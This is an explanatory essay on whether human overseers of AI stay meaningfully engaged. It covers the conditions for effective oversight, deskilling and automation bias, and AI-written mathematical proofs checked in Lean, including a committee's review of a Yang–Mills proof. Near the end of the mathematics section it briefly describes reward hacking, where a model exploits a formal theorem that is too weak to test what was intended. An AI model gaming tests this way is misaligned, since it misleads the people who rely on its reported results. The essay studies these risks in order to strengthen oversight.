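# Can human overseers stay meaningfully engaged when they depend on the AI they supervise?

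## What an overseer needs, and how reliance on the AI can erode it

Human oversight of AI means having a person check an AI system's work and correct or stop the system when it goes wrong. Legislators in the European Union and elsewhere require it for uses they regard as high-risk, and many companies promise it to their customers. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, defines it as monitoring AI-supported tasks, and intervening in them, to reduce risks. The person who does this is called an overseer or reviewer.

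Oversight assumes that the overseer can tell good work from bad, and AI progress has weakened that assumption. According to *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, experts with PhDs correctly answer roughly 65% of the questions on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, while the leading model of 2026 answers roughly 94%. The article also describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing and signing contracts drafted by an AI, without writing any herself. She learned to notice when a clause is missing by drafting hundreds of contracts, and at some point in those two years she may lose that skill. From then on, she would be approving contracts that she could neither write nor properly check alone.

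Her firm could still truthfully report that a human reviews every contract. But the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), counts oversight as meaningful only where the person's active involvement improves the decisions. This requires the overseer to be meaningfully engaged, which means understanding enough to find errors, having the power to act on them, and being attentive and willing enough to do so.

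### Four conditions of effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) splits these requirements into four conditions and defines an overseer as effective if and only if all four hold. The Dagstuhl seminar took up these conditions a year later.

The overseer needs epistemic access, which means enough knowledge of the situation, though not perfect knowledge, to see that something is going wrong and which action would help. A doctor with little experience of a disease has poor access to an AI's diagnosis of it, because she can't easily tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one. The lawyer also has poor epistemic access.

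Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Overseers lack it when their stop button does not work or when nobody acts on their written reviews. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. An override that is available for only a fraction of a second gives overseers hardly any more causal power.

They use "self-control" to mean that the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and follow through, which includes keeping attention on the job. Their example is a person who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Lack of sleep has the same effect, and neither kind of lapse is a character flaw.

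Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. Suppose a racist supervises a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer has access, power and self-control, but is worse than no overseer. More ordinary failures come from the job itself. A personnel manager's duty to watch for unfairness can conflict with a duty to invite only the strongest-looking candidates. A reviewer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding the system.

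Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which access, power and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. It follows that an overseer who could not have known, or could not have acted, is not morally responsible for the harm, whatever their formal role. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework paper that grew out of the seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. The seminar's participants also wrote a story about such an arrangement. Otto, a border agent, once made decisions that mattered to national security. AI systems take over, his role shrinks to a formality, and new oversight rules meant to secure human responsibility leave him feeling powerless and burnt out.

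The four conditions are a definition that Sterz and colleagues, a group of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, reached by reasoning rather than experiment. They deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and power vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts. The scheme is most useful for locating a failure. Employers and designers largely determine how much causal power an overseer has throughout the job, but access, self-control and intentions can all erode as the overseer works.

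### Epistemic dependence and what it puts at risk

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, described people who have good reason to believe something only because a trusted source has the evidence for it. They do not have that evidence themselves and may be unable to assess it. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer in this way. Hardwig thought such belief could be entirely rational, and for a member of the public it plainly can be.

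An overseer is in an odder position, because their job is to assess the evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case most influenced it, and then drops her own medical reasoning. Lange calls the result "epistemic dependence without epistemic understanding".

An overseer who relies on the AI immediately loses understanding of the case at hand. Even a radiologist with twenty years' experience may know almost nothing about a scan she has just approved with little scrutiny. Her skill is separate and changes over months or years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish deskilling, where people lose a skill through lack of practice, from the case of a newcomer who never learns the skill because the AI does the work that would have taught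 him. This difference affects the remedy, because a surgeon who is out of practice can refresh her skill, while a newcomer has to learn it for the first time.

Dependence can also weaken the sense of agency, the experience of being the one who causes an action and its results. This feeling can differ from a person's actual causal power. Someone pressing a stop button that doesn't work may feel in charge, while someone who has full authority to overrule the machine but never finds a reason to may come to feel like Otto. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops and on the psychology of work design, links the feeling to performance because motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

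### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Most of this problem is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft flight decks, starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and wants to remove him from the system. The designer automates everything he can. The operator is left to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and to watch the machine and take over if it fails, even though nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them.

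Operators also lose practice when automation does the work. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings above and below the target. Physical skill of this kind fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when he has to take over. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall what they use often, and because this sort of knowledge grows only through use and feedback. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills", but Bainbridge warned that their successors would not have those skills.

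The cases that do come back to the human are the hard ones. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average, but they are probably neither at that moment. They also lack a feel for the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find out what the process was doing. Operators responding to an alarm don't have that time.

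Watching for events that should raise an alarm is no easier. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A company can add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. It can also make operators keep a log, but they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

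Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in companies installing a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to check it. She called checking the computer "an impossible task". If it applies fully specified rules faster and to more variables than a person can, nobody can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why the operator's should prevail when the two disagree.

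She also noticed how the arrangement affected operators. At one plant, managers had to be present through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Operators who know they can take over have some standing in their own eyes and their colleagues'. Without that skill, the job is very boring but still carries great responsibility.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on a few dozen earlier studies and some anecdotes, and parts of it apply to AI better than others. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. A lawyer reviewing a contract has an afternoon rather than seconds, so the limits on vigilance and the difficulty of checking in real time affect her less than someone watching a live system. But she can still get out of practice, even without time pressure.

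In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction, and summarize it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." Their evidence includes studies of people who rely heavily on AI, developers' own reports of losing touch with the code they review, and early brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. This evidence makes the mechanism plausible but does not establish how large the effect is or how fast it sets in.

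### Automation bias and the measures of an overseer's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. A reviewer who skips a file because no warning appeared shows it just as much as one who follows a wrong recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people do not consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The weak form looks like ordinary negligence, but the strong form is stranger because the person has done the checking and then disregarded what it showed.

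Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational for overseers to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Romeo and Conti (2025) conclude in their research review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, that explanations from the AI may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to reduce automation bias, while more effort at verification does reduce complacency.

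Measuring how well an overseer performs requires counting their decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as signal detection, the framework psychologists use to study how people pick out real signals from noise. The catch rate is the share of the AI's real errors or dangerous actions that the overseer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of correct or harmless outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the overseer accepts.

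Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and four imaginary overseers review them.

| Overseer | Errors stopped (of 50) | Good outputs rejected (of 950) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 40 | 19 | 80% | 2% | 94.1% |
| Rejects at random | 3 | 56 | 6% | 6% | 94.1% |
| Suspicious | 45 | 190 | 90% | 20% | 76.5% |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

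The attentive overseer and the one who rejects at random have the same approval rate, but the first lets 10 errors through and the second 47, so a firm that logs only approvals cannot tell them apart. The catch rate alone is also misleading, because the suspicious overseer has the highest one but rejects a fifth of the good work. An overseer whose catch rate equals their false alarm rate is not distinguishing good work from bad at all.

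The figures also illustrate Bainbridge's point about rare failures. If the AI improved until only 5 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, and the attentive overseer's rates stayed the same, she would stop 4 errors and reject about 20 good outputs. Five in six of her rejections would then be wrong, up from one in three. Her colleagues would probably find her a nuisance, and she might well start to doubt herself, though she would be as good at spotting errors as before. Her employer would have only five real errors from which to judge her. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the AI's output to test whether the overseer catches them. This would also give the employer more cases to count.

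None of these rates measures unaided performance, which is how well the person would do with the AI switched off and is where deskilling shows. Unaided performance and the catch rate may not change together, since a skilled person may be inattentive and an unskilled one may still catch glaring errors. Which measure matters depends on the overseer's purpose, and Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding aims. Handover, where the human takes over from a failed system, depends on unaided performance. Error detection depends on the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Synergy means that the human and AI together do better than either alone, so establishing it requires scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

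### The case for relying on the AI anyway

People have always relied on tools and experts they cannot check. Patients do not check their doctors' work, and few people who use a calculator could work out a square root by hand. On this view, losing a skill that machines have made unnecessary matters little, and the current worries may fade as people learn when to trust AI, much as they did with search engines.

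Lange sets out a sharper version before arguing against it. If an AI is reliably better than you in some domain, your best route to the truth is to adopt its answer outright, because mixing in your own judgement can only make the answer less accurate on average. For example, if an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time overrules it whenever they disagree, the final answer is always hers, and accuracy falls to 80%. She improves accuracy only if she can identify the disagreements in which she is more likely to be right.

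Sometimes that division of labour works. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI offers a short list of answers that contains the correct one with a set probability. If the list has a single entry, the AI decides; otherwise a person chooses from it. On certain tasks, people chose more accurately when limited to the list. So a person with an AI may well do better than the same person alone, and a hospital or court that refused the help in order to preserve its staff's skills would serve its patients or defendants worse.

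Mitchell and colleagues answer the comparison with search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. Following a multi-step plan as it runs is harder than judging a web page. This reply is persuasive for agents, but less so for an AI that drafts a contract and then waits.

Lange's own answer is that the user should defer to the AI by default. The user should hold back if the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself, if there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has evidence the AI probably did not consider. This seems about right as a rule for an overseer, but it still requires skill. An employer can write down the AI's proven domain, and a second expert can supply the disagreement, but the lawyer still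 has to know what belongs in the contract to notice that the AI has overlooked something.

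## Mathematicians and proofs written by AI

Mathematicians now have to judge proofs that they could not have written. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers produced by its AI models. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, computers cannot efficiently find approximate answers even slightly better than those existing methods give. Aaronson wrote the next day in *Shtetl-Optimized*, his blog on theoretical computer science, that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

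His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's model Astra how reliably one component of the proof accepts good inputs and rejects bad ones, and it pieced an answer together from claims scattered across the paper. She was unusually well placed to judge the proof, but she needed an AI to find out what another AI's paper claimed.

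Mathematics is also about the easiest field for humans to oversee, because people can check a proof by computer without having to trust its author. If human understanding is still needed in mathematics, it is probably needed in other fields too.

### The committee on the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Jaffe and Witten set out the problem in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. A solution must prove that the theory is well defined and that it has a "mass gap", a smallest possible energy above that of empty space.

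In autumn 2026 OpenAI brought a proof of existence to five physicists, who had neither expected nor asked for it. Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the group, which included Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the problem description. OpenAI supplied an ordinary written argument and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

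The committee started with the Lean version. Douglas and colleagues reported in their second statement that in early November they were comparing its definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal argument with the written one. They left the computer to check that the formal proof was valid.

The committee published its conclusions on 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). It wrote that for a problem like this one the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but this theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

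A cruder example shows how a test can be too weak. Some very simple theories, in which particles never affect one another, meet the conditions physicists have listed that any quantum field theory should meet. A theorem that there is a theory meeting these conditions would therefore be true, and a computer would accept its proof, but nobody would learn anything about the strong force from it.

The committee's other criticism was that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction rests on. Many mathematicians, in turn, objected that the committee was keeping the proof from them while it checked. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short, fixed delay was worthwhile, but they conceded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. They released the rest of OpenAI's material the same day, marking it as unassessed and noting the problems they already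 knew of.

This is good evidence that human oversight can add something even when a machine has checked every step. However, five leading specialists, one of whom had helped write the official statement of the problem, took several weeks to assess one result. Few of the other papers will get that sort of attention.

### What Lean guarantees

A mathematician (or an AI) who uses Lean writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as computer code. A core program called the kernel then checks each step of the proof against the rules of logic, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails, whoever or whatever wrote it. The kernel can have faults, and Lean has had at least one that affected its ability to keep out false proofs. Even so, a proof that passes is about as certain as anything in mathematics.

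The weak point of a proof checked in Lean is the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean code appear to express the theorem. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

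That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than its author intended is more dangerous. Suppose the code covered only the case where a and b are equal. The equation would become 2aⁿ = cⁿ, and any solution would make the n-th root of 2 a fraction, which is easy to disprove. Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, under the name of a theorem that took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove.

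An expert would spot that at a glance, but most research statements are much longer. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, the library of mathematics that human experts have checked. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

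In that case, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one of the groups had been wrong, the list would probably have been incomplete, making the theorem false and a proof impossible. But this indirect check would not catch a definition that let in too much, because that would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

A simpler mistake is to assume that the Lean code attached to a paper covers the paper's main result. OpenAI's release contained 722 papers, nearly half of them with some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who read "checked in Lean" on the cover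 and looked no further would have been mistaken about what the computer had checked.

Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines of code, and the Xena author's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to check it. He could vouch for the code only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

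Lean also doesn't show why a proof works, which of its ideas are new, or who came up with them. Some people expected humans and proof checkers to divide this work well. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity from before the AI breakthroughs, suggested that referees with proof checkers could spend less time on correctness and more on deciding whether a result deserves publication. The Yang–Mills committee worked roughly this way, but the arrangement assumes that referees can still understand a result well enough to judge it.

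### Trusting the people who hold the evidence

Mathematicians and scientists depended on each other's evidence long before AI. Hardwig built his 1985 argument around a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of a short-lived kind of particle. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the team as a whole and not to any of its members.

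In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added a case from mathematics. Louis de Branges had a long proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a problem from 1916 about functions of complex numbers, but one step required an inequality he could not prove. A colleague, Walter Gautschi, tested the inequality by computer, and Richard Askey then recognised it as one he and George Gasper had already proved. A seminar in Leningrad later worked through the whole proof and confirmed it. Hardwig argued that even a mathematician, who is supposed to believe only what he can prove, relies on other people's skill and character. Those people have to be truthful, competent, careful and realistic about the limits of their own knowledge.

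An AI-written proof fits this picture badly. At least one of the 99 physicists understood each piece of the work, so one could say the team understood all of it. When OpenAI released its proofs, many had a central idea that no person or group understood. Counting the AI as a member of the team doesn't help an overseer, whose job is to check that member.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a language model to be truthful or conscientious in Hardwig's sense. People can measure a model's competence, but the other qualities on his list apply more naturally to the company that trained the model and chose what to announce.

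Lean removes much of the need for this trust, because a valid formal proof stays valid even if its author is a liar. Someone who believes today that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is again trusting people, mostly the programmers who wrote Lean and five physicists who say that the formal theorem means what it should. Those physicists had to check the theorem's meaning themselves, because everyone else was relying on them to do so.

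### Judging an expert from outside

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree when he can't follow their technical arguments. The novice can still consider how each expert handles the other's objections, whether other experts agree, what credentials the two have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Even an experienced mathematician may need the same kinds of evidence when faced with a thousand pages of unfamiliar constructions.

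Goldman thought that track records might be the best of these. The difficulty is that a novice can't tell whether an expert's past answers were correct either. Goldman's answer was that novices can later check some claims that they couldn't check when the expert made them. Only an astronomer can work out that an eclipse will happen on a certain day fifty years from now, but on that day anyone can see whether it does.

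Lean does something similar for proofs. Any competent user can see whether the code compiles, so an AI's record on formal validity is unusually easy to establish. It is much harder to establish how often the AI's formal statements match what people meant, because each comparison takes an expert. OpenAI's release illustrates the difference. By mid-November the company had retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Few people had read the papers closely, so the low number of retractions partly reflects how little checking had been done.

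The 2025 post on Computational Complexity made a related comparison between air travel and machine-learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees. People board planes because of aviation's safety record, though few understand the physics. Relying on that record is sensible because everyone hears about a crash. But a theorem that is slightly weaker than its title suggests can sit in a library for years without anybody noticing.

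Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they are not independent. In Goldman's probabilistic account, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose 90% of an AI's proofs are right. If a second source endorses every proof, the chance that an endorsed proof is right remains 90%, and adding more such sources doesn't change it. If the second source endorses 95% of the right proofs but also 80% of the wrong ones, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the AI, the chance rises only to about 91%. If it endorsed just 20% of the wrong ones, the chance would be about 98%.

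Two copies of one model are close to the first case, and two models trained on much the same text may be close to the second. Lean is a far better second check because its kernel does not reason the way the model does. The committee was valuable for a similar reason, since it already had its own idea of what Yang–Mills theory is when it read the formal theorem.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in announcing that it has solved a famous problem. It is less clear whether the model has interests, but training can give it something with a similar effect. Developers worry about "reward hacking", where a model meets the literal terms of a test in a way that its designers did not want. A reward-hacking model would exploit a formal theorem that is slightly too weak. Nothing suggests that this happened with Yang–Mills, where the proof went on to pass the harder tests, but the risk is a good reason for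 somebody other than the AI's developer to write the test.

That leaves the ability to answer questions, where AI may mislead people most. Goldman accepted that a novice could learn something from watching one expert meet every objection quickly while the other struggled, but he also warned that speakers can cultivate a smooth manner. A language model nearly always answers quickly and smoothly, even when it is wrong, so fluency is little evidence that an answer is right. Moshkovitz could use Astra's answer because she knew what a sensible answer would look like and could compare it with the paper.

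### When an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski defended a much stronger form of trust in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), borrowing the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. She argued that if I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the matter out myself, the authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons instead of being weighed with them. The case for adopting a reliable AI's answer outright comes from this argument.

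Jennifer Lackey objected, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), that someone who has set aside all of her own reasons has no way to notice when the authority says something outrageous. She thought of experts as advisers, who give evidence and explain it while the listener keeps using her own judgement. Zagzebski's reply is that people use their own conscientious judgement to decide whom to treat as an authority. But that judgement is about the source in general, so it will not necessarily help people spot one bad answer from a source that usually deserves trust.

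Both of them seem to be right about different parts of the Yang–Mills case. Zagzebski's advice is good for judging whether the formal proof is valid. A physicist who thinks step 40,000 looks odd should assume that Lean is right and she is wrong. But the same attitude would have been a mistake in judging whether the formal theorem captures Yang–Mills theory. If the committee had let OpenAI's choice of theorem replace their own view of what the theory requires, they would have accepted a test that was too weak.

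Philosophers have begun to argue about whether an AI can be an epistemic authority. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that an AI cannot be an expert by itself, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. But they think a person who uses an AI well can form a joint agent with it, and that this joint agent can have expertise. Rico Hauswald is more permissive in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), and questions the assumption that an authority must hold beliefs and intend to pass them on, an assumption that would rule out AI from the start.

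Lange accepts that some AI systems have earned the status through reliability. But he would have users weigh an AI's output as one more reason alongside their own, partly because AI systems give few outward signs when they are failing. A human expert may hesitate or refer you to somebody else when a question is beyond her expertise.

Since AI began proving famous conjectures, it has become harder to argue that it lacks the relevant abilities. But whether people credit it with those abilities makes little difference to an overseer. Even if she accepts that the AI is better at proving theorems than anyone alive, she still needs to know whether it proved what she asked for.

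### Making authors show that they understand

If outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone understands an AI-assisted result, one option is to make the person responsible for it show that they understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. It adds that such authors could not explain their result in a talk or answer basic questions about it.

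The STOC call for papers allows authors to use AI freely, but they must disclose any substantial use. Every listed author must be human, and the authors are fully responsible for what they submit. An author who submits an AI-written proof is therefore in much the same position as any other overseer, answerable for work they did not do themselves.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require each submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how they overcame the difficulties. Authors may prepare slides with AI, but a human must give the talk, which "should reflect the authors' own understanding". The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

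Under that last rule, a correct proof of an important theorem can be rejected because its authors can't explain it. The rule makes sense because the STOC committee sees the conference as a place where researchers learn from each other, as well as a way to certify truths. They can't learn much from a speaker who doesn't understand the paper.

The video has clear weaknesses as a test of understanding. Nobody can interrupt a recording with a question, and an author could learn a script that an AI wrote. According to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), reviewers would probably recognise such a script, and faking the entire video would be too expensive for now. The greater concern in the post is that reviewers will mark down non-native English speakers. Only one author has to appear, so one person who understands the work can cover for several colleagues who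 don't.

*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement from a group of theory faculty that proposes a tougher standard for hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and would test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than they used to. One suggested method is a chalk talk, in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard. Questioners can ask why an assumption is necessary or what breaks without it, which is much harder to prepare for with a script. But a chalk talk also takes hours of experts' time per candidate, which is too much for a conference with more than a thousand papers.

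Fortnow says the older signals are losing their value. Authors will word their AI disclosures carefully once their careers depend on what they disclose, and some recommendation letters now appear to be AI-written. He suggests that an AI interviewer could examine candidates on their own research, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about this.

Nobody knows yet whether any of this works. STOC calls its rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027. The limit of five submissions per author and the video may have put some people off, but submissions still doubled, from about 800 at each of the two previous meetings to 1,665 on STOC's public list for 2027. To find out whether the videos reveal understanding, the organisers could question a sample of authors live and compare the results with reviewers' impressions of their videos.

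### Whether trust without understanding is enough

Justified trust is enough reason to believe a theorem. A mathematician who refused to use a machine-checked result until she understood the proof herself would give up a great deal of knowledge without becoming more accurate.

Oversight requires more, because somebody has to compare what the AI did with what people wanted. The Yang–Mills committee could strengthen OpenAI's test only because its members knew what was missing from it. They did not need to be capable of inventing the proof, and may not have needed to follow most of it. An overseer of mathematics therefore needs to understand much less than an author does, but trust can't replace that understanding. An AI critic might help by pointing out possible mismatches between the formal statement and the informal one, but a person would still have to know what the theorem was supposed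 to state.

It is less clear how people will acquire that knowledge in future. Gross, Jaffe and their colleagues learned what Yang–Mills theory requires by doing physics themselves for decades. The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman thinks this kind of learning is the main reason to keep training mathematicians. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that years of doing mathematics give people the judgement they will need once machines supply the proofs, and that nobody can govern a world of machine thinking "if everyone defers blindly to automated outputs". He wants mathematically trained people spread throughout industry and government as defence in depth.

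Braverman also worries about morale. Many people in the field already talk as if it were settled that humans will become irrelevant, and he thinks this resignation spreads. He argues that mathematicians should openly take charge of deciding which questions are worth asking. A machine can help them explore the options, but it can't decide what matters to them. He thinks their judgments will have influence only while plenty of people still do mathematics.

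Braverman is defending his own profession, and he offers an argument rather than data. The committee's experience supports the narrower claim that judging a theorem takes expertise, but it does not show that people must spend years proving theorems to gain that expertise. Perhaps students could learn to judge statements by studying definitions and counterexamples, and leave the proofs to machines. Bainbridge's warning about the successors of skilled plant operators gives some reason to doubt this, but nobody has yet trained a generation of mathematicians that way and compared them with the previous one.

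Outside mathematics, people have fewer grounds for trusting an AI's answer. No proof-checking kernel can certify that a family needs help or that an applicant qualifies for a benefit, and later events may never show whether the answer was correct. The official who signs the decision has to rely on the system's record and on the people who built the system, often with no say in whether to use it.

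## The policy alienation scale and what it can measure in AI reviewers

Public servants often have to carry out policies that they did not choose and do not believe in. In 2008 the Dutch government changed how it paid for mental healthcare. Psychologists, psychiatrists and psychotherapists had previously claimed money for each session, but now they received a standard rate for each disorder, such as mild depression. In one large survey, about 90% of them wanted the government to abandon the policy.

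Tummers (2012), in *Policy alienation of public professionals*, built a questionnaire to measure what he calls policy alienation, a professional's psychological disconnection from a policy they have to carry out.

Many AI reviewers are in a similar position. Management buys the system, the law or the company's own rules require a human check, and the reviewer has to do it. A reviewer who feels powerless, or who sees no point in the work, may stop checking carefully. The reviewer would then lack fitting intentions, which are harder to observe than a broken stop button, so a tested questionnaire would be useful.

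### Powerlessness and meaninglessness

The idea of alienation goes back to Karl Marx, who argued that workers who do not own what they make come to feel estranged from themselves. In 1959 the sociologist Melvin Seeman split alienation into parts that researchers could study separately. *Examining the Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Usage on Work Engagement* lists them as powerlessness, meaninglessness, normlessness, isolation and self-estrangement.

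Tummers kept Seeman's concepts of powerlessness and meaninglessness. Seeman defined powerlessness as a person's expectation that their behaviour cannot bring about the outcomes they want. Tummers divided it by what a professional might influence: the content of the policy (strategic), how their organisation carries it out (tactical), and individual cases (operational). He divided meaninglessness into doubts about whether the policy serves society and doubts about whether it helps the professional's clients.

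| Sub-dimension | Items | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic powerlessness | 3 | "We professionals were completely powerless during the introduction of the policy" |
| Tactical powerlessness | 6 | "Professionals were not listened to over the introduction of the policy in my organization" |
| Operational powerlessness | 6 | "Working with the policy feels like a harness in which I cannot easily move" |
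| Societal meaninglessness | 4 | "Overall, I think that the policy leads to goal 1" |
| Client meaninglessness | 4 | "The policy is contributing to the welfare of my clients" |

People rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5. Agreeing with either of the meaninglessness items in the table lowers the alienation score. Researchers replace placeholders such as "policy", "clients" and "goal 1" with terms from the case they are studying. The scale has 23 items for a policy with one goal, and each further goal adds four.

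### How Tummers tested the scale

Tummers wrote ten items for each sub-dimension, discussed them with 21 experts and kept the best six. He then sent the survey to 1,800 randomly chosen members of two Dutch mental-health associations. Only 478 (27%) replied, but the most common reason people gave for not replying was that they did not work with the new payment system. The respondents also resembled the profession in sex and, roughly, in age.

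Tummers next ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If operational powerlessness is a distinct feeling, someone who agrees with one of its items should tend to agree with the others. After he dropped some weak or unclear items, the powerlessness items fell into the three groups he had predicted. The meaninglessness items fell into one group for client meaninglessness and three for the policy's goals. He had expected four groups for the goals, but respondents did not distinguish transparency about costs from transparency about quality.

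Researchers usually use Cronbach's alpha to check whether a group of items is consistent, and they commonly want a value of at least 0.70. If k items have an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so it rises with both the number of items and their average correlation. The three strategic items scored 0.74, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.49. The other groups scored between 0.82 and 0.91.

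The professionals were quite alienated, averaging 3.82 out of 5. Client meaninglessness was highest, at 4.28. Tummers also tested whether the scores were related to other attitudes as the theory predicts. More alienated professionals were much less willing to support the change or make time for it (a correlation of −0.59) and slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.18). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 35% for willingness and 3% for job satisfaction, so someone can like their job and still feel alienated from a particular policy.

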